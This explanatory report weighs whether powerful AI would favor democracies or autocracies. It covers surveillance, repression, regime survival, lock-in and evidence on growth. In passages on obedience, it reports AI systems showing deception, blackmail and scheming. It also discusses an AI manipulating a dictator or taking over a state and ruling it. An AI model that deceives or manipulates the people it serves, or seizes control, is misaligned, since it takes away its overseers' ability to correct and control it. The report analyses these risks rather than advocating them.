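# Whether powerful AI would favor democracies or autocracies

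## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence gives governments new ways to watch and persuade people, govern, and fight, and scholars and policymakers disagree about whether democracies or autocracies will gain more from them. Some expect AI to strengthen autocracies because it makes surveillance and censorship cheaper and could free rulers from their dependence on soldiers and officials. Others expect open societies to use it better. Still others think a country's existing courts, laws and parties will determine how its government uses the technology.

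The dispute is older than today's AI. In the early 2000s, the spread of the internet raised hopes that it would free people living under authoritarian rule. *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* (2024), the introduction to a journal's special issue, recounts that after the failed transitions of the Arab Spring, scholars turned to how authoritarian governments used the internet for control. The prospect of AI that outperforms human experts at most intellectual work is newer, and some developers expect such AI within a year or two.

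### What "favor" can mean

People who argue over whether AI favors autocracies are often talking about different outcomes. One is regime survival, where AI favors autocracies if it lowers the yearly chance that an autocratic regime falls, and lowers it by more than it does for democracies. A regime can outlast its ruler, as the Soviet regime did when Leonid Brezhnev ousted Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) built a dataset that distinguishes the fall of a regime from the fall of a ruler. For countries of more than a million people between 1946 and 2010, they recorded when each autocratic regime began and ended, how it collapsed, and whether a democracy or another autocracy replaced it.

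A regime can govern badly and still last a long time, so performance is a separate question from survival. Performance here means how well a state uses AI to run better services and grow its economy faster. In *AI and Democracy*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, George and Klaus (2026) found that governments are already using AI to improve the quality and reach of public services. They add that good services help keep democracies legitimate and stable. Autocracies can buy much of the same software, so the comparison depends on which kind of state gets more out of it.

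Power over other states is a separate matter. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, expects advanced AI to become the main source of military and economic strength. His *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. If he is right, whichever kind of regime is ahead in AI will gain power over other states.

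Finally, AI could increase the number of autocracies even if existing ones last no longer, because elected leaders could use it to escape the limits on their power. Democracies normally have safeguards that stop armies and intelligence services from turning on the population. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries that AI tools could get around those safeguards because so few people are needed to operate them.

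AI can improve some of these outcomes for a country while worsening others. Suppose a one-party state uses AI to search its officials' messages, calls and bank records for signs of disloyalty. Plots become harder to organize, and the regime probably lasts longer. But officials who know they are monitored become careful about what they write, and a provincial governor has one more reason not to report a failed harvest. The leadership then makes policy on worse information, growth suffers, and over a decade or two the state loses ground to its rivals.

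For reasons like these, *Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* rejects the search for one overall verdict on whether AI strengthens or weakens democracy. Each outcome can then have its own answer, though the answers may be connected. In Amodei's worst case, for example, a state uses AI both to make revolt at home practically impossible and to overpower other countries.

### Which countries count as what

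In this report, an autocracy is a regime in which citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections. The most widely cited counts of autocracies come from the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, which uses ratings by thousands of country experts to sort countries into four types. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the end of 2025.

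| Type | What sets it apart | Countries | Share of world population | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair elections, plus courts and a legislature that constrain the executive and protect civil liberties | 31 | 7% | Germany, Japan, Taiwan |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections with adequate freedom of speech and association, but weaker limits on the executive | 56 | 19% | United States, Brazil, United Kingdom |
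| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections that fall short of free and fair | 57 | 46% | India, Russia, Türkiye |
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 | 28% | China, Saudi Arabia, North Korea |

That makes 92 autocracies and 87 democracies, compared with 91 and 88 in the previous year's edition. The change of one country means little, because V-Dem places 21 countries so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be from 74 to 95, and it recalculates past years with every edition. The longer trends are more reliable. Liberal democracies fell from 45 in 2009 to 31, and closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35.

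Much of the movement is democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts, media and rights. The United States is the most prominent recent case. In 2025, for the first time in more than fifty years, V-Dem did not classify it as a liberal democracy, mainly because Congress constrained the president far less than before. Its election scores stayed about the same. The case matters for AI because the limits on government that separate a liberal democracy from an electoral one would also have to stop a government from using AI against its own citizens.

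### What autocrats have to worry about

If AI changes how long autocracies last, it will do so by changing dangers that autocrats already face. One is revolt from below. Every autocrat shuts most people out of power and has to keep them from acting together against him, by concessions or by force. Milan Svolik calls this the problem of authoritarian control in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) and illustrates it with Romania in 1989. After nearly a decade of severe shortages, riots broke out in Timișoara, and a rally in the capital, Bucharest, turned against the dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu. He offered the crowd higher salaries, and when that failed he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests then spread across the country, and the army refused to keep using force against the population. Ceaușescu was arrested within three days, then executed after a summary military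 trial.

Insiders bring down far more dictators than popular uprisings do. No dictator controls enough resources to rule alone, so he shares power with generals, party bosses or relatives. No court can enforce the bargain, and violence is always available as a last resort. His allies' only real way to deter him from taking more than his share is to threaten to replace him. Svolik counted how dictators lost office between 1946 and 2008, excluding those who died naturally or left through a constitutional procedure, such as an election or a hereditary succession. In the 303 cases where he could establish how the dictator fell, insiders removed 205, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratize, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16.

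These figures may understate how much crowds matter. They cover only rulers who fell, so they leave out revolts that the police prevented, and popular anger can also be what moves insiders to act. They also count leaders rather than regimes, and many coups replace one autocrat with another while the regime survives. Still, the figures show that a tool aimed only at the public would miss the most common threat to an autocratic ruler.

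Some rulers, such as Stalin and Fidel Castro, have escaped that threat by gathering so much power that their inner circles could no longer credibly challenge them. In Svolik's account, such rulers tend to stay in power for a long time. An AI system that exposed plots early might make this kind of personal rule easier to establish.

The information problem is an autocrat's difficulty in learning what people and officials really think, because fear makes them hide it. Ceaușescu, for example, himself called the rally that led to his downfall. He meant to condemn the Timișoara riots before a friendly crowd in Bucharest, but the roughly 100,000 people who came grew unruly and demanded that he resign. Years of repression had kept opposition quiet, so he could not tell how much of it there was.

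An autocrat and his allies also lack information about each other, because each side hides its intentions. Svolik argues that regular meetings of bodies such as China's Politburo Standing Committee help because they let each side check on the other before a misunderstanding becomes a confrontation. Democracies get much of this information from elections, a free press and open complaint. Researchers have begun to test whether AI could give autocrats a substitute, or whether it would only learn from what people say when they are afraid to speak openly.

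Reducing one of these dangers can increase another. An army strong enough to crush an uprising is also strong enough to remove the ruler, and harsher policing makes people hide more of what they think.

### Powerful AI, and the systems of late 2026

The term "powerful AI" comes from Amodei, who defined it in 2024 and repeated the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He means a system that surpasses Nobel Prize winners in most relevant fields, from biology and engineering to writing. It can do anything a person can do through a computer, including giving instructions to people and operating laboratory equipment or robots, and it can complete tasks lasting days or weeks without supervision. The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at perhaps ten to a hundred times human speed, separately or in teams. In June 2026 Amodei thought such a system was likely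 if recent trends held for only another year or two. He runs a company that is trying to build one, and other forecasters may differ on the date, but the definition does not depend on his forecast.

Today's best models already meet parts of the definition. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, has solved two open problems in theoretical physics. He also cites Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, who considers the model "almost" artificial general intelligence, or a jagged version of it, very strong at some things and weak at others. The models are weaker at ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks that its own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades the results as it would an employee's. Hong, Burnham and Bye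 (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models averaged 65 percent, whereas older models had failed every task in an earlier attempt. When Hong (2026) tested six models the following month in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, none reached the standard Epoch expects of its staff.

American companies build the strongest of these systems, and China comes second. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that Fable 5.2 led publicly available models on December 3, 2026, and that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with freely downloadable parameters, was about three months behind. By V-Dem's latest classification, the United States is an electoral democracy, though close enough to the line that it might still be a liberal democracy, and China is a closed autocracy.

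### How far evidence about older tools carries over

Powerful AI does not exist yet, so nobody has measured its effect on any regime. Researchers have studied its predecessors, including facial-recognition cameras, censorship software, and networks of automated propaganda accounts. How far each finding applies to powerful AI depends on its subject.

Findings about governments' choices should carry over fairly well to powerful AI. Which states buy surveillance systems, whom they target and whether a judge can stop them depend on motives and laws, which a better model doesn't change by itself. A ruler with powerful AI would still have to consider popular unrest, the loyalty of generals and flattering reports from subordinates.

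Findings about how much a tool achieves are much less secure. A camera network can match a face to a name, but police officers still have to follow up the match and make the arrest. If a study found that cameras barely reduced protest, the cause might be a shortage of officers, which powerful AI could remove. Amodei's warning centers on this dependence on people. He argues that today's autocracies need people to carry out their orders, and that there are limits to how inhumane people are willing to be. Better cameras in Bucharest would not have changed the army's refusal to carry out Ceaușescu's orders, whereas armed drones built to obey every order would have carried them out. Amodei also expects a powerful system to read billions of conversations and identify people who disagree with the government even if they have never said so. The effects of software that blocks forbidden words and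 topics are a poor guide to the effects of such a system.

*Democratization in the age of artificial intelligence* places the break earlier, in the machine learning of the past decade, which lets a government or company automatically tailor predictions, messages and decisions to each person. This argument concerns what the technology makes possible and does not show how much regimes have changed as a result. But it gives a reason to treat censorship software from the 2000s and a modern recommendation algorithm as different kinds of evidence.

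The error could also be in the opposite direction. A camera network serves only its owner, whereas citizens, journalists and defense lawyers can also use a general-purpose AI system. Amodei has proposed that anyone facing government action should have a right to AI as capable as the government's own. If people had that right, studies of cameras would overstate how much AI favors the government. If the government could deny them such AI, as Amodei fears, those studies would more likely understate the danger.

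## The case that AI favors autocracies

No single writer makes the whole case that AI favors autocracies, but several arguments fit together into one. The historian Yuval Noah Harari supplied the best-known part in *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment studies digital repression, which means using surveillance, censorship, online propaganda, internet shutdowns and targeted arrests to raise the cost of opposition. He explained what AI could do for a ruler's security forces. In January 2026 Amodei extended the argument to powerful AI. Years earlier, the economist Bryan Caplan had asked what could make a totalitarian regime last indefinitely, in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Combined, their arguments run like this:

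1. Dictatorships used to perform badly because they concentrated information and decisions in one place. With AI, Harari writes, that habit "may become their decisive advantage in the 21st century." How well AI can inform a ruler whose subjects are afraid to speak bears on this premise, and so does the record of earlier information technologies.
2. AI makes it much cheaper to find and deter opponents. The most direct test is whether places in China that bought facial recognition for their police had fewer protests afterwards.
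3. Repression has always needed people willing to carry it out, and Amodei writes that "AI-enabled autocracies would not have such limits." The evidence includes how many people today's surveillance still employs and what armies did when rulers ordered them to shoot.
4. Citizens and weaker states could not resist, because they would lack comparable AI. This depends on whether courts and legislatures can restrain a government's use of AI, and on how long one country's AI can stay ahead of another's.
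5. A regime with these tools could also make sure that no future leader loosened its control. Caplan holds that "succession is the key to longevity." The only evidence so far is how past totalitarian regimes ended.

Proponents conclude that AI will make autocracies last longer and help elected leaders turn democracies into autocracies. In the worst case, they think, it will produce lock-in, in which a repressive regime becomes practically impossible to remove.

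One premise can be false while others are true. For example, machines that replace soldiers could make a ruler much safer even if cameras prevent little unrest.

### Central control as a strength

Harari treats democracy and dictatorship as two ways of processing data. Democracies spread information and decisions among many people and institutions, while dictatorships gather both at the center. With twentieth-century technology, no central office could process all the information it needed and decide quickly enough. Harari says this is partly why the Soviet Union made far worse decisions than the United States and its economy fell far behind.

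Machine learning changes this, he argues, because it works better with more data. A government that ignored privacy and put everything about a billion people into one database would get much better algorithms than one with partial information on a million. If it ordered all its citizens to have their DNA sequenced and hand over their medical records, it would gain an immense advantage in medical research. Andrew Ng, who founded the Google Brain research group, described the same tendency that month. Axios' *Artificial intelligence is giving tyrants a brand new advantage* (2018) quotes him saying that big data and fast computers let information flow quickly to the center.

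Harari also thinks AI could weaken the public's bargaining power. The people who made the Russian, Chinese and Cuban revolutions were vital to their economies. If automation makes many workers unnecessary, they may lose their political power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores an extreme version in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a tail risk.

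The claim about data looks weaker now than it did in 2018. The leading general-purpose models learn largely from text that companies in any country can collect, and American companies build the best of them, although China's government can demand far more personal data from its citizens. Harari's point holds up better for specialized systems that learn from personal records, such as those that recognize faces or predict disease. Soviet factory managers also sent planners false reports, a problem that faster computers would not have solved. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, similarly argues that an AI system trained on a fearful population learns from evasive and censored signals.

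### Cheaper police and fewer disloyal ones

In *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Repression* (2019), Feldstein sets aside economic performance and argues that AI gives autocrats three advantages in repression, concerning the loyalty of their agents, the cost of surveillance, and challengers from outside the regime.

An autocrat relies on police, soldiers and informers whose interests differ from his own. They may take bribes, exaggerate threats to get bigger budgets, refuse to shoot, or turn their weapons on him. Economists call this a principal-agent problem, because the ruler (the principal) cannot fully observe or control the agents who act for him. Software that identifies protesters cannot defect, and it replaces some of the people who could. In a 2023 interview with J. J. Gould, Feldstein said that AI is cheaper and less politically risky for autocrats than relying wholly on old-fashioned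 security forces.

AI reduces the work of surveillance by reading communications and matching records. Feldstein's *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Could Threaten Democracy* (2019) describes security forces using AI to search social media posts, text messages, emails and phone calls for people who might threaten the regime. In *How Artificial Intelligence Is Reshaping Repression* (2019), he argues that AI also makes older tools more useful by linking them. A street camera linked to a national photo database can identify people in a crowd, and software that searches social media can then show what they have been writing. Andrea Kendall-Taylor, Erica Frantz and Joseph Wright add in *Foreign Affairs* (2020) that people who assume the state is watching them change their behavior without any use of force.

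By "external" challengers Feldstein means opponents outside the ruling elite, such as protesters and opposition parties. He argues that they became the greater danger after the Cold War. Kendall-Taylor and her coauthors give figures in the same article, which Diendan reposted as *How Technology Strengthens Autocracy*. Coups ousted about a third of the 198 authoritarian regimes that collapsed between 1946 and 2000, and protests ousted about 16 percent. Between 2001 and 2017, coups ousted about 9 percent, and mass movements toppled twice as many regimes as coups did.

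Svolik found that insiders removed most of the dictators who fell. These figures make a tool against crowds look more valuable than his do, but they count regimes and separate out the recent years, which his do not. Even so, coups and protests together explain little more than a quarter of the recent collapses. Elections matter too, and Feldstein includes electoral defeat among the popular threats. He expects rulers who must hold elections to use AI alongside ballot-stuffing and voter suppression, for example by sending voters personalized disinformation or faking recordings of their opponents.

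The loyalty advantage is still small in practice. In the same interview, Feldstein said that tens of thousands of security officers carry out predictive policing in Xinjiang, the Chinese region where the state has detained Uyghurs on a huge scale. *How the CCP Outsources Surveillance* (2026) reports that the Chinese Communist Party finds digital surveillance of so many people technologically demanding and has hired corporations to help. Software has made each officer in Xinjiang more effective, but the state still needs a great many people to cooperate.

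All of this shows that autocracies gain from AI, but not that they gain more than democracies do. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, compares the two in *The Super-Scary Theory of the 21st Century*. He worries that the digital technologies creating order in autocracies are creating chaos in democracies, where governments cannot simply suppress false information. His examples include AI-made fakes that circulated around an election in Slovakia and, in his view, appear to have swung it. One election is weak evidence, and Smith thinks it is far too early to tell whether the pattern will last.

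### Amodei's four tools

Feldstein describes tools that make security forces more effective. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei considers a ruler who hardly needs security forces. The four uses of powerful AI that worry him most would each take over work that rulers now have to entrust to people.

Fully autonomous weapons would replace soldiers. Amodei imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled by powerful AI and coordinated across the world by an even more powerful system. Such a force might defeat any army, and it could suppress dissent at home by following every citizen.

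AI surveillance would replace informers and analysts. Amodei thinks powerful AI could probably break into any computer system, so a government could read private messages without a phone company's help. It could then find disloyal groups as they formed and break them up.

AI propaganda would target people individually. Some users already form romantic attachments to chatbots or develop delusions while talking to them. Amodei infers that a much more capable assistant could, after years of interacting with people, lead many or even most of them to adopt whatever views its owner chose. People under that influence might accept repression they would otherwise rebel against.

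The last tool is strategic advice from what Amodei calls a "virtual Bismarck", after the statesman who unified Germany. It could plan diplomacy, military campaigns and economic policy, and work out how best to use the other three tools. Autocrats normally face a trade-off between loyalty and competence, because able subordinates could overthrow them and loyal ones often govern badly. An AI adviser would also appeal to them because it could be brilliant without having an army or a following of its own.

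The evidence for these tools is uneven. Armed drones are already central to the war in Ukraine, though they are not yet fully autonomous, and governments use AI for surveillance. The claim about propaganda has the least support, since harm to some heavy users of chatbots does not show that an AI could change most people's political views. Amodei grants that the weapons and the strategic advice have legitimate uses in defending democracies, but he thinks the tools inherently tend to favor autocracies.

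### Whom to fear, and two objections

Amodei ranks the actors who might abuse AI by their access to it, the political power they start with and their history of repression. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines advanced AI with autocratic rule and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. He thinks AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome in China and in the autocracies that buy its surveillance technology.

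Democracies with advanced AI come second, since a few people could use it to get around democratic safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centers come third. They cannot build leading models, but they could seize the data centers and run existing models on them. AI companies come last. They have the most expertise and daily contact with enormous numbers of users, but they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state.

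Amodei ranks the leading democracies, above all the United States, as a greater concern than any autocracy except China, because he fears any government that can act without many people's cooperation. His argument is therefore broader than a claim that today's autocracies will win. He has an interest in the subject, since his company competes with Chinese developers and supplies American defense and intelligence agencies, but he also includes companies like his own in the ranking.

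One objection to Amodei's fears of conquest is that nuclear weapons would deter it. He replies that powerful AI might find and destroy nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Or one state might take over another through surveillance and propaganda alone, so that no moment clearly justified a nuclear response. He admits that none of this may be feasible, but argues that the stakes are too high to rely on nuclear deterrence. Even if deterrence did prevent conquest, it would not protect citizens from repression by their own government.

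Another objection is that people will develop countermeasures, such as drones that shoot down drones, better cyberdefense and ways to make people resistant to propaganda. Amodei answers that these will work only if the defenders have comparable AI, so safety depends on a balance of power. That balance might not last, because each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the leader could pull further ahead. He therefore wants democracies to keep advanced chips from China and reach powerful AI first.

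Whether a leader could pull away is disputed. In 2008, Caplan considered a similar scenario, in which a country uses a breakthrough in AI or nanotechnology to subjugate the rest of the world. He thought it highly implausible because modern communications would spread the breakthrough too quickly. The narrow gap between American and Chinese models in late 2026 fits his view. But it does not refute Amodei, whose argument concerns a stage when AI does most of the work of improving AI. A lead of a few months might matter much more then than it does now.

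Even a stable balance of power would not protect ordinary people. Amodei describes a world divided into autocratic spheres, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, in which no power can defeat the others but each represses its own population. He writes that citizens would find it very hard to overthrow these governments, "since the populations don't have powerful AI to defend themselves."

### How a regime could become permanent

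Caplan draws a similar fear from history. He argues that totalitarian regimes, which try to control nearly every part of life, changed because new leaders were unwilling to keep inflicting the suffering that such control required, not because of resistance from below. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure when they were starving millions of people. Khrushchev later released most of Stalin's slave laborers, Deng Xiaoping moved China toward free markets, and Gorbachev's limited reforms grew until the Soviet Union collapsed.

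Caplan argues that these successors softened mainly because freer countries existed. Senior officials saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could shut itself off, as North Korea has, but it would stop learning from other countries and fall behind them militarily. This dilemma would disappear if the whole world were totalitarian. It would also ease if a few totalitarian blocs divided the world among them, because no leader could see a better alternative and each bloc would have to keep up only with other stagnant ones.

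Romania does not fit this account well, since a popular revolt brought down Ceaușescu. But the revolt came after Communist governments elsewhere in Eastern Europe had begun to fall, so Gorbachev's reforms had already improved its chances. Caplan is also generalizing from a few regimes.

Caplan thought that better surveillance was unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, because the Soviet state after Stalin kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He saw the main danger to such a regime as hidden skeptics inside the party, whom cameras would not expose. He thought totalitarianism was more likely to be prolonged by brain scans, drugs that make people docile, genetic screening, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. But the surveillance he had in mind was devices like Orwell's two-way television. Amodei describes a system that could identify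 people who disagree without ever saying so, which is what Caplan expected brain scans to do.

Caplan estimated a 5 percent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise within a thousand years and then last at least a thousand years. His estimate rises to 25 percent if the number of independent countries falls to one, and drops to 0.1 percent if that number does not decrease. He presents these numbers as guesses, but they show that his worry rests largely on world government.

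Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, would offer another solution to the problem of succession. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI would make it possible to store a detailed statement of a regime's goals digitally and preserve it exactly, with many copies to protect against damage. AI systems could then run the regime's institutions according to those goals. A human successor may reinterpret or abandon a predecessor's aims, but copies of an AI system could check one another for changes. *AGI and Lock-in* concludes that such institutions could pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions, if they were powerful enough to defend themselves against outsiders.

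80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* argues that a regime would have to dominate a large part of the world before it could make itself permanent, and no totalitarian state has come close. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that both steps might happen quickly. It estimates a more than one-in-three chance that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, will begin within ten years, and it expects new ways of making power permanent to follow in quick succession.

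Today's systems can contribute to only some of the steps toward lock-in:

| What the regime must do | What today's systems offer | What would need powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the public from organizing | Cameras, censorship and message scanning, with police to make the arrests | Drones that follow and confront people without police |
| Find skeptics within the elite | Searches of what officials write and say | Detection of views that officials never express |
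| Have its orders carried out | Some savings in staff | Weapons and administrators that need almost no staff |
| Keep its goals after the leader dies | Almost nothing | AI institutions with fixed goals, or medicine that greatly extends the leader's life |
| Withstand foreign rivals | Some military and economic advantage | A lead big enough to defeat them, or several equally matched repressive blocs |

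Existing AI tools help regimes most with controlling crowds, which Caplan thought a committed totalitarian regime could already do. If he is right, these tools add little to the risk of a permanent regime, even if they help an ordinary autocracy survive protests.

The steps that need powerful AI also need it to be obedient. Harari assumed in 2018 that AI would probably always obey its human masters, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's institutions work only if the AI keeps to the goals it started with. Amodei is less confident. Elsewhere in *The Adolescence of Technology*, he reports that AI systems have shown deception, blackmail and scheming, and he describes training them to follow instructions as more an art than a science. An autocrat who replaced his generals with such systems would no longer have to fear a coup by the generals, but he could not be sure the systems were loyal either.

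## The case that AI favors democracies

There are four main arguments that AI favors democracies. Harari argues that AI systems that may be disloyal are a much greater danger to an autocrat than to a government with working courts and a legislature. The other arguments are that AI will hide a dictator's mistakes from him, that open societies are better at inventing and using new technology, and that AI will give ordinary people abilities they can use against their rulers. The four arguments are independent. For example, if dictators learned to keep AI obedient, it could still mislead them about what their people want.

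### Mistakes a dictator cannot see

Every government has to find out whether its policies worked. In a democracy, voters, opposition parties and reporters tell it, sometimes unfairly. An autocrat silences these people to stay in power, so he loses that feedback. Machine learning looks like a solution, because software can estimate the public mood from what people write and do, without an election.

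Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022) argue in *Spirals of Delusion* that an autocrat who relies on AI to understand his country tends to get his own beliefs back. His ideology shapes what the software looks for, which records it learns from and how officials read the results. Suppose a program learns to spot dissidents from arrest records. It picks out the groups that the police already suspect, the police arrest more of them, and the new arrests seem to prove the program right. Software that deletes complaints from social media also deletes warnings of real problems, and a government that floods the internet with propaganda finds it harder to tell what people really think.

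Democracies build biased AI systems too, but people there can contest those systems. If hiring software rejects applicants of one race, those applicants can protest with some chance of success. In an autocracy, few people dare to protest, and the officials in charge are often prejudiced against the same group.

The worst examples in *Spirals of Delusion* did not involve AI. Provincial officials reported false statistics that hid the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed about 30 million people. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, China built an online system for reporting diseases, but when a similar virus appeared in Wuhan in late 2019, local officials did not use the system and punished the doctor who raised the alarm. Better technology did not help because the officials had reasons to withhold information from Beijing.

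A formal model in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a University of Chicago working paper, supports part of the argument. It concerns the trade-off between loyal and competent subordinates, whereas *Spirals of Delusion* is about bad information. In the model, repression makes a dictator safer now but gives him more to lose later. He therefore values loyalty more and competence less, which makes a disastrous decision more likely. If AI makes repression easier, rulers may be more likely to fall into this pattern.

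But bad decisions do not always bring down the regime that makes them. The Chinese Communist Party survived the famine, and Caplan thought totalitarian regimes were most secure when they were starving millions. The argument therefore gives better reason to expect autocracies to govern badly than to fall. Farrell and his coauthors do not present it as good news for democracies either. They think Putin invaded Ukraine partly because he misjudged Ukrainian morale and his own army, and they warn that AI could strengthen the factions in autocracies that want to seize territory.

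The argument is also dated, because Farrell and his coauthors wrote mainly about systems that classify and predict. A ruler in 2026 can ask a general-purpose model to find the flaws in his policies, and he can keep an uncensored model for himself while the public gets a censored one. How much this would help him depends partly on the model's training data, and researchers have begun to test the effects of censoring that data. AI can also damage the feedback that democracies rely on. Contractors for American telecommunications companies once flooded a regulator with fake public comments, which were easy to detect because they were nearly identical. A language model could write 20,000 different comments, which would be harder to detect.

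### Who controls the dictator's AI

Six years after *Why Technology Favors Tyranny*, Harari published *Nexus* (2024), a history of how information shapes societies, and gave a reason for dictators to fear AI. He argued in a Spotmedia interview, *AI is not all good news for dictators*, that autocrats have usually had most to fear from their own subordinates. This is consistent with Svolik's count of how dictators fell. In Harari's view, a ruler who gives AI a great deal of power gains a new subordinate that may be more capable than he is and that he does not know how to control.

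A democracy would be harder for an AI to capture than an autocracy. Even if an AI learned to manipulate the American president, Harari says, it might still meet resistance from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies. In an authoritarian system it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual." If a dictator relies on AI to read his officials' messages and it warns him that his interior minister is planning a coup, no free press or independent court can check the warning, and any official he consults may be a suspect too. Whoever controls the warnings could decide which ministers he dismisses.

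*AI futures* (2026), an essay on Harari's ideas, argues that a country with many centers of power can notice and correct a misbehaving AI, whereas a centralized one is more likely to let AI run things. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the way authoritarian states secure obedience, through threats and appeals to loyalty, honor and sacrifice. An AI system can imitate loyalty, but the state cannot frighten it into confessing or complying. The paper adds that if AI succeeds economically, it will leave the regime with more unemployed and angry citizens just when its AI systems are least predictable.

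Barcelona City Council's review, *Nexus: Power is information*, objects that Harari attributes intentions to AI, when even very advanced AI is a tool. The deception and scheming that Amodei has reported in AI systems weaken this objection. Harari's argument also does not require AI to have intentions. A security chief, an engineer or a foreign supplier with access to the system could use it to steer the ruler, in effect carrying out a hidden coup.

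A wary dictator could protect himself by running several systems that check one another, or by not relying on any of them. Harari said in a speech that the only thing still missing for an algorithmic takeover is for people at the top to trust the algorithm. His contrast with democracies also assumes that their checks work. Congress now constrains the president less than it did when Harari chose his American example, which weakens the example.

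This argument seems to contradict what Harari wrote in 2018, that AI might turn the concentration of information from a handicap into a decisive advantage. He still thinks that is possible. In the same Spotmedia interview he says that replacing officials with AI might make Soviet-style central control superior, and he fears a future Ceaușescu who could watch everyone without the 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers of the Securitate, Romania's secret police. The two arguments differ because in 2018 he expected AI to obey its human masters, while the later one depends on the possibility that it will not.

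Both arguments can be true, because one concerns how well a centralized state works and the other concerns who runs it. An AI-run state could be efficient and repressive while the AI controlled its official ruler. Each decision a ruler hands to AI may therefore make his state more efficient and his own position weaker. A cautious dictator would give up some efficiency to keep people in charge, while a reckless one might rule very effectively for years before he lost control. Either way, the people he governs could remain just as unfree, and an AI that had taken over one state would threaten democracies too. Deccan Herald's *Will AI shape our political future*, another review of *Nexus*, calls the ruler's difficulty an alignment problem, AI researchers' term for the problem of getting a system to pursue its owner's goals. Democracies have the same problem, but more people in them are in a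 position to notice it.

### Openness and growth

People who expect open societies to win the AI competition often point to what made those societies prosperous. New companies can challenge established ones, immigrants bring skills, and scientists can follow evidence that embarrasses the government. If these conditions make countries richer and more inventive, the same conditions should also help countries build better AI and find better uses for it.

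The best-known evidence concerns wealth in general. In *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues (2019) studied 175 countries from 1960 to 2010, a period with 122 transitions to democracy and 71 away from it. To limit the effect of errors in any single index, they counted a country as democratic only when several sources agreed.

Their main difficulty was that countries tend to become democracies just after their economies have shrunk. A comparison that ignores the slump can make democracy look worse or better than it is. They used three methods to deal with this:

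- They compared each country with its own past while accounting for its GDP in recent years. Twenty-five years after a lasting transition, GDP per person was about 20 percent higher than it would otherwise have been.
- They estimated how likely each country was to democratize given its recent GDP, and used this to compare new democracies with autocracies in similar economic condition. The gain was 20 to 25 percent.
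- They used regional waves of democratization. When countries in the same region with a similar political history become democratic, a country's own chance of doing so rises for reasons largely separate from its economy. Their preferred estimate by this method was about 25 percent.

A gain of 20 percent over 25 years is about 0.7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Acemoglu told MIT News that new democracies are not noticeably richer than nondemocracies after five or six years. If powerful AI arrives within a few years, a country that democratizes now would see little of the benefit before then.

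Established democracies have had longer to gain, but democracy accounts for little of their wealth. Marginal Revolution's *Is Democracy Doomed?* (2019) reports that democracies in the sample averaged $8,149 in GDP per person, against $2,074 for nondemocracies. Adding 20 percent to the lower figure would close only about 7 percent of the gap. Acemoglu and his coauthors identify possible causes of democracy's effect on GDP, including more investment, economic reform, better schooling and health care, and less unrest. Their evidence for these causes is weaker than for the overall effect, and it does not isolate immigration or free inquiry.

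Later estimates are less favorable to democracy. Eberhardt (2022), in *Democracy, Growth, Heterogeneity, and Robustness*, let democracy's effect on growth vary by country and found an average long-run gain of 10 percent. Boese-Schlosser and Eberhardt (2024), in *How Does Democracy Cause Growth?*, traced the effect to underlying institutions that determine the extent of markets, people's incentives and opportunities, and the distribution of political power. This matters for AI because an elected government can weaken some of these institutions while still holding elections.

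Yusuke Narita's *Curse of Democracy* (2021) found that democracy reduced GDP growth between 2001 and 2020. His *Democracy and Growth in the 21st Century* (2025) found the same pattern in satellite measurements of night-time light, which governments cannot inflate as they can official statistics. He used five sets of instrumental variables, which are factors that influence whether a country is democratic but should not affect its growth in any other way. He suggests that growth suffered because many electoral democracies turned to populism and protectionism, which reduced trade and investment. If he is right, democracies' economic advantage depends on staying open to trade and investment, which they have often failed to do in recent years.

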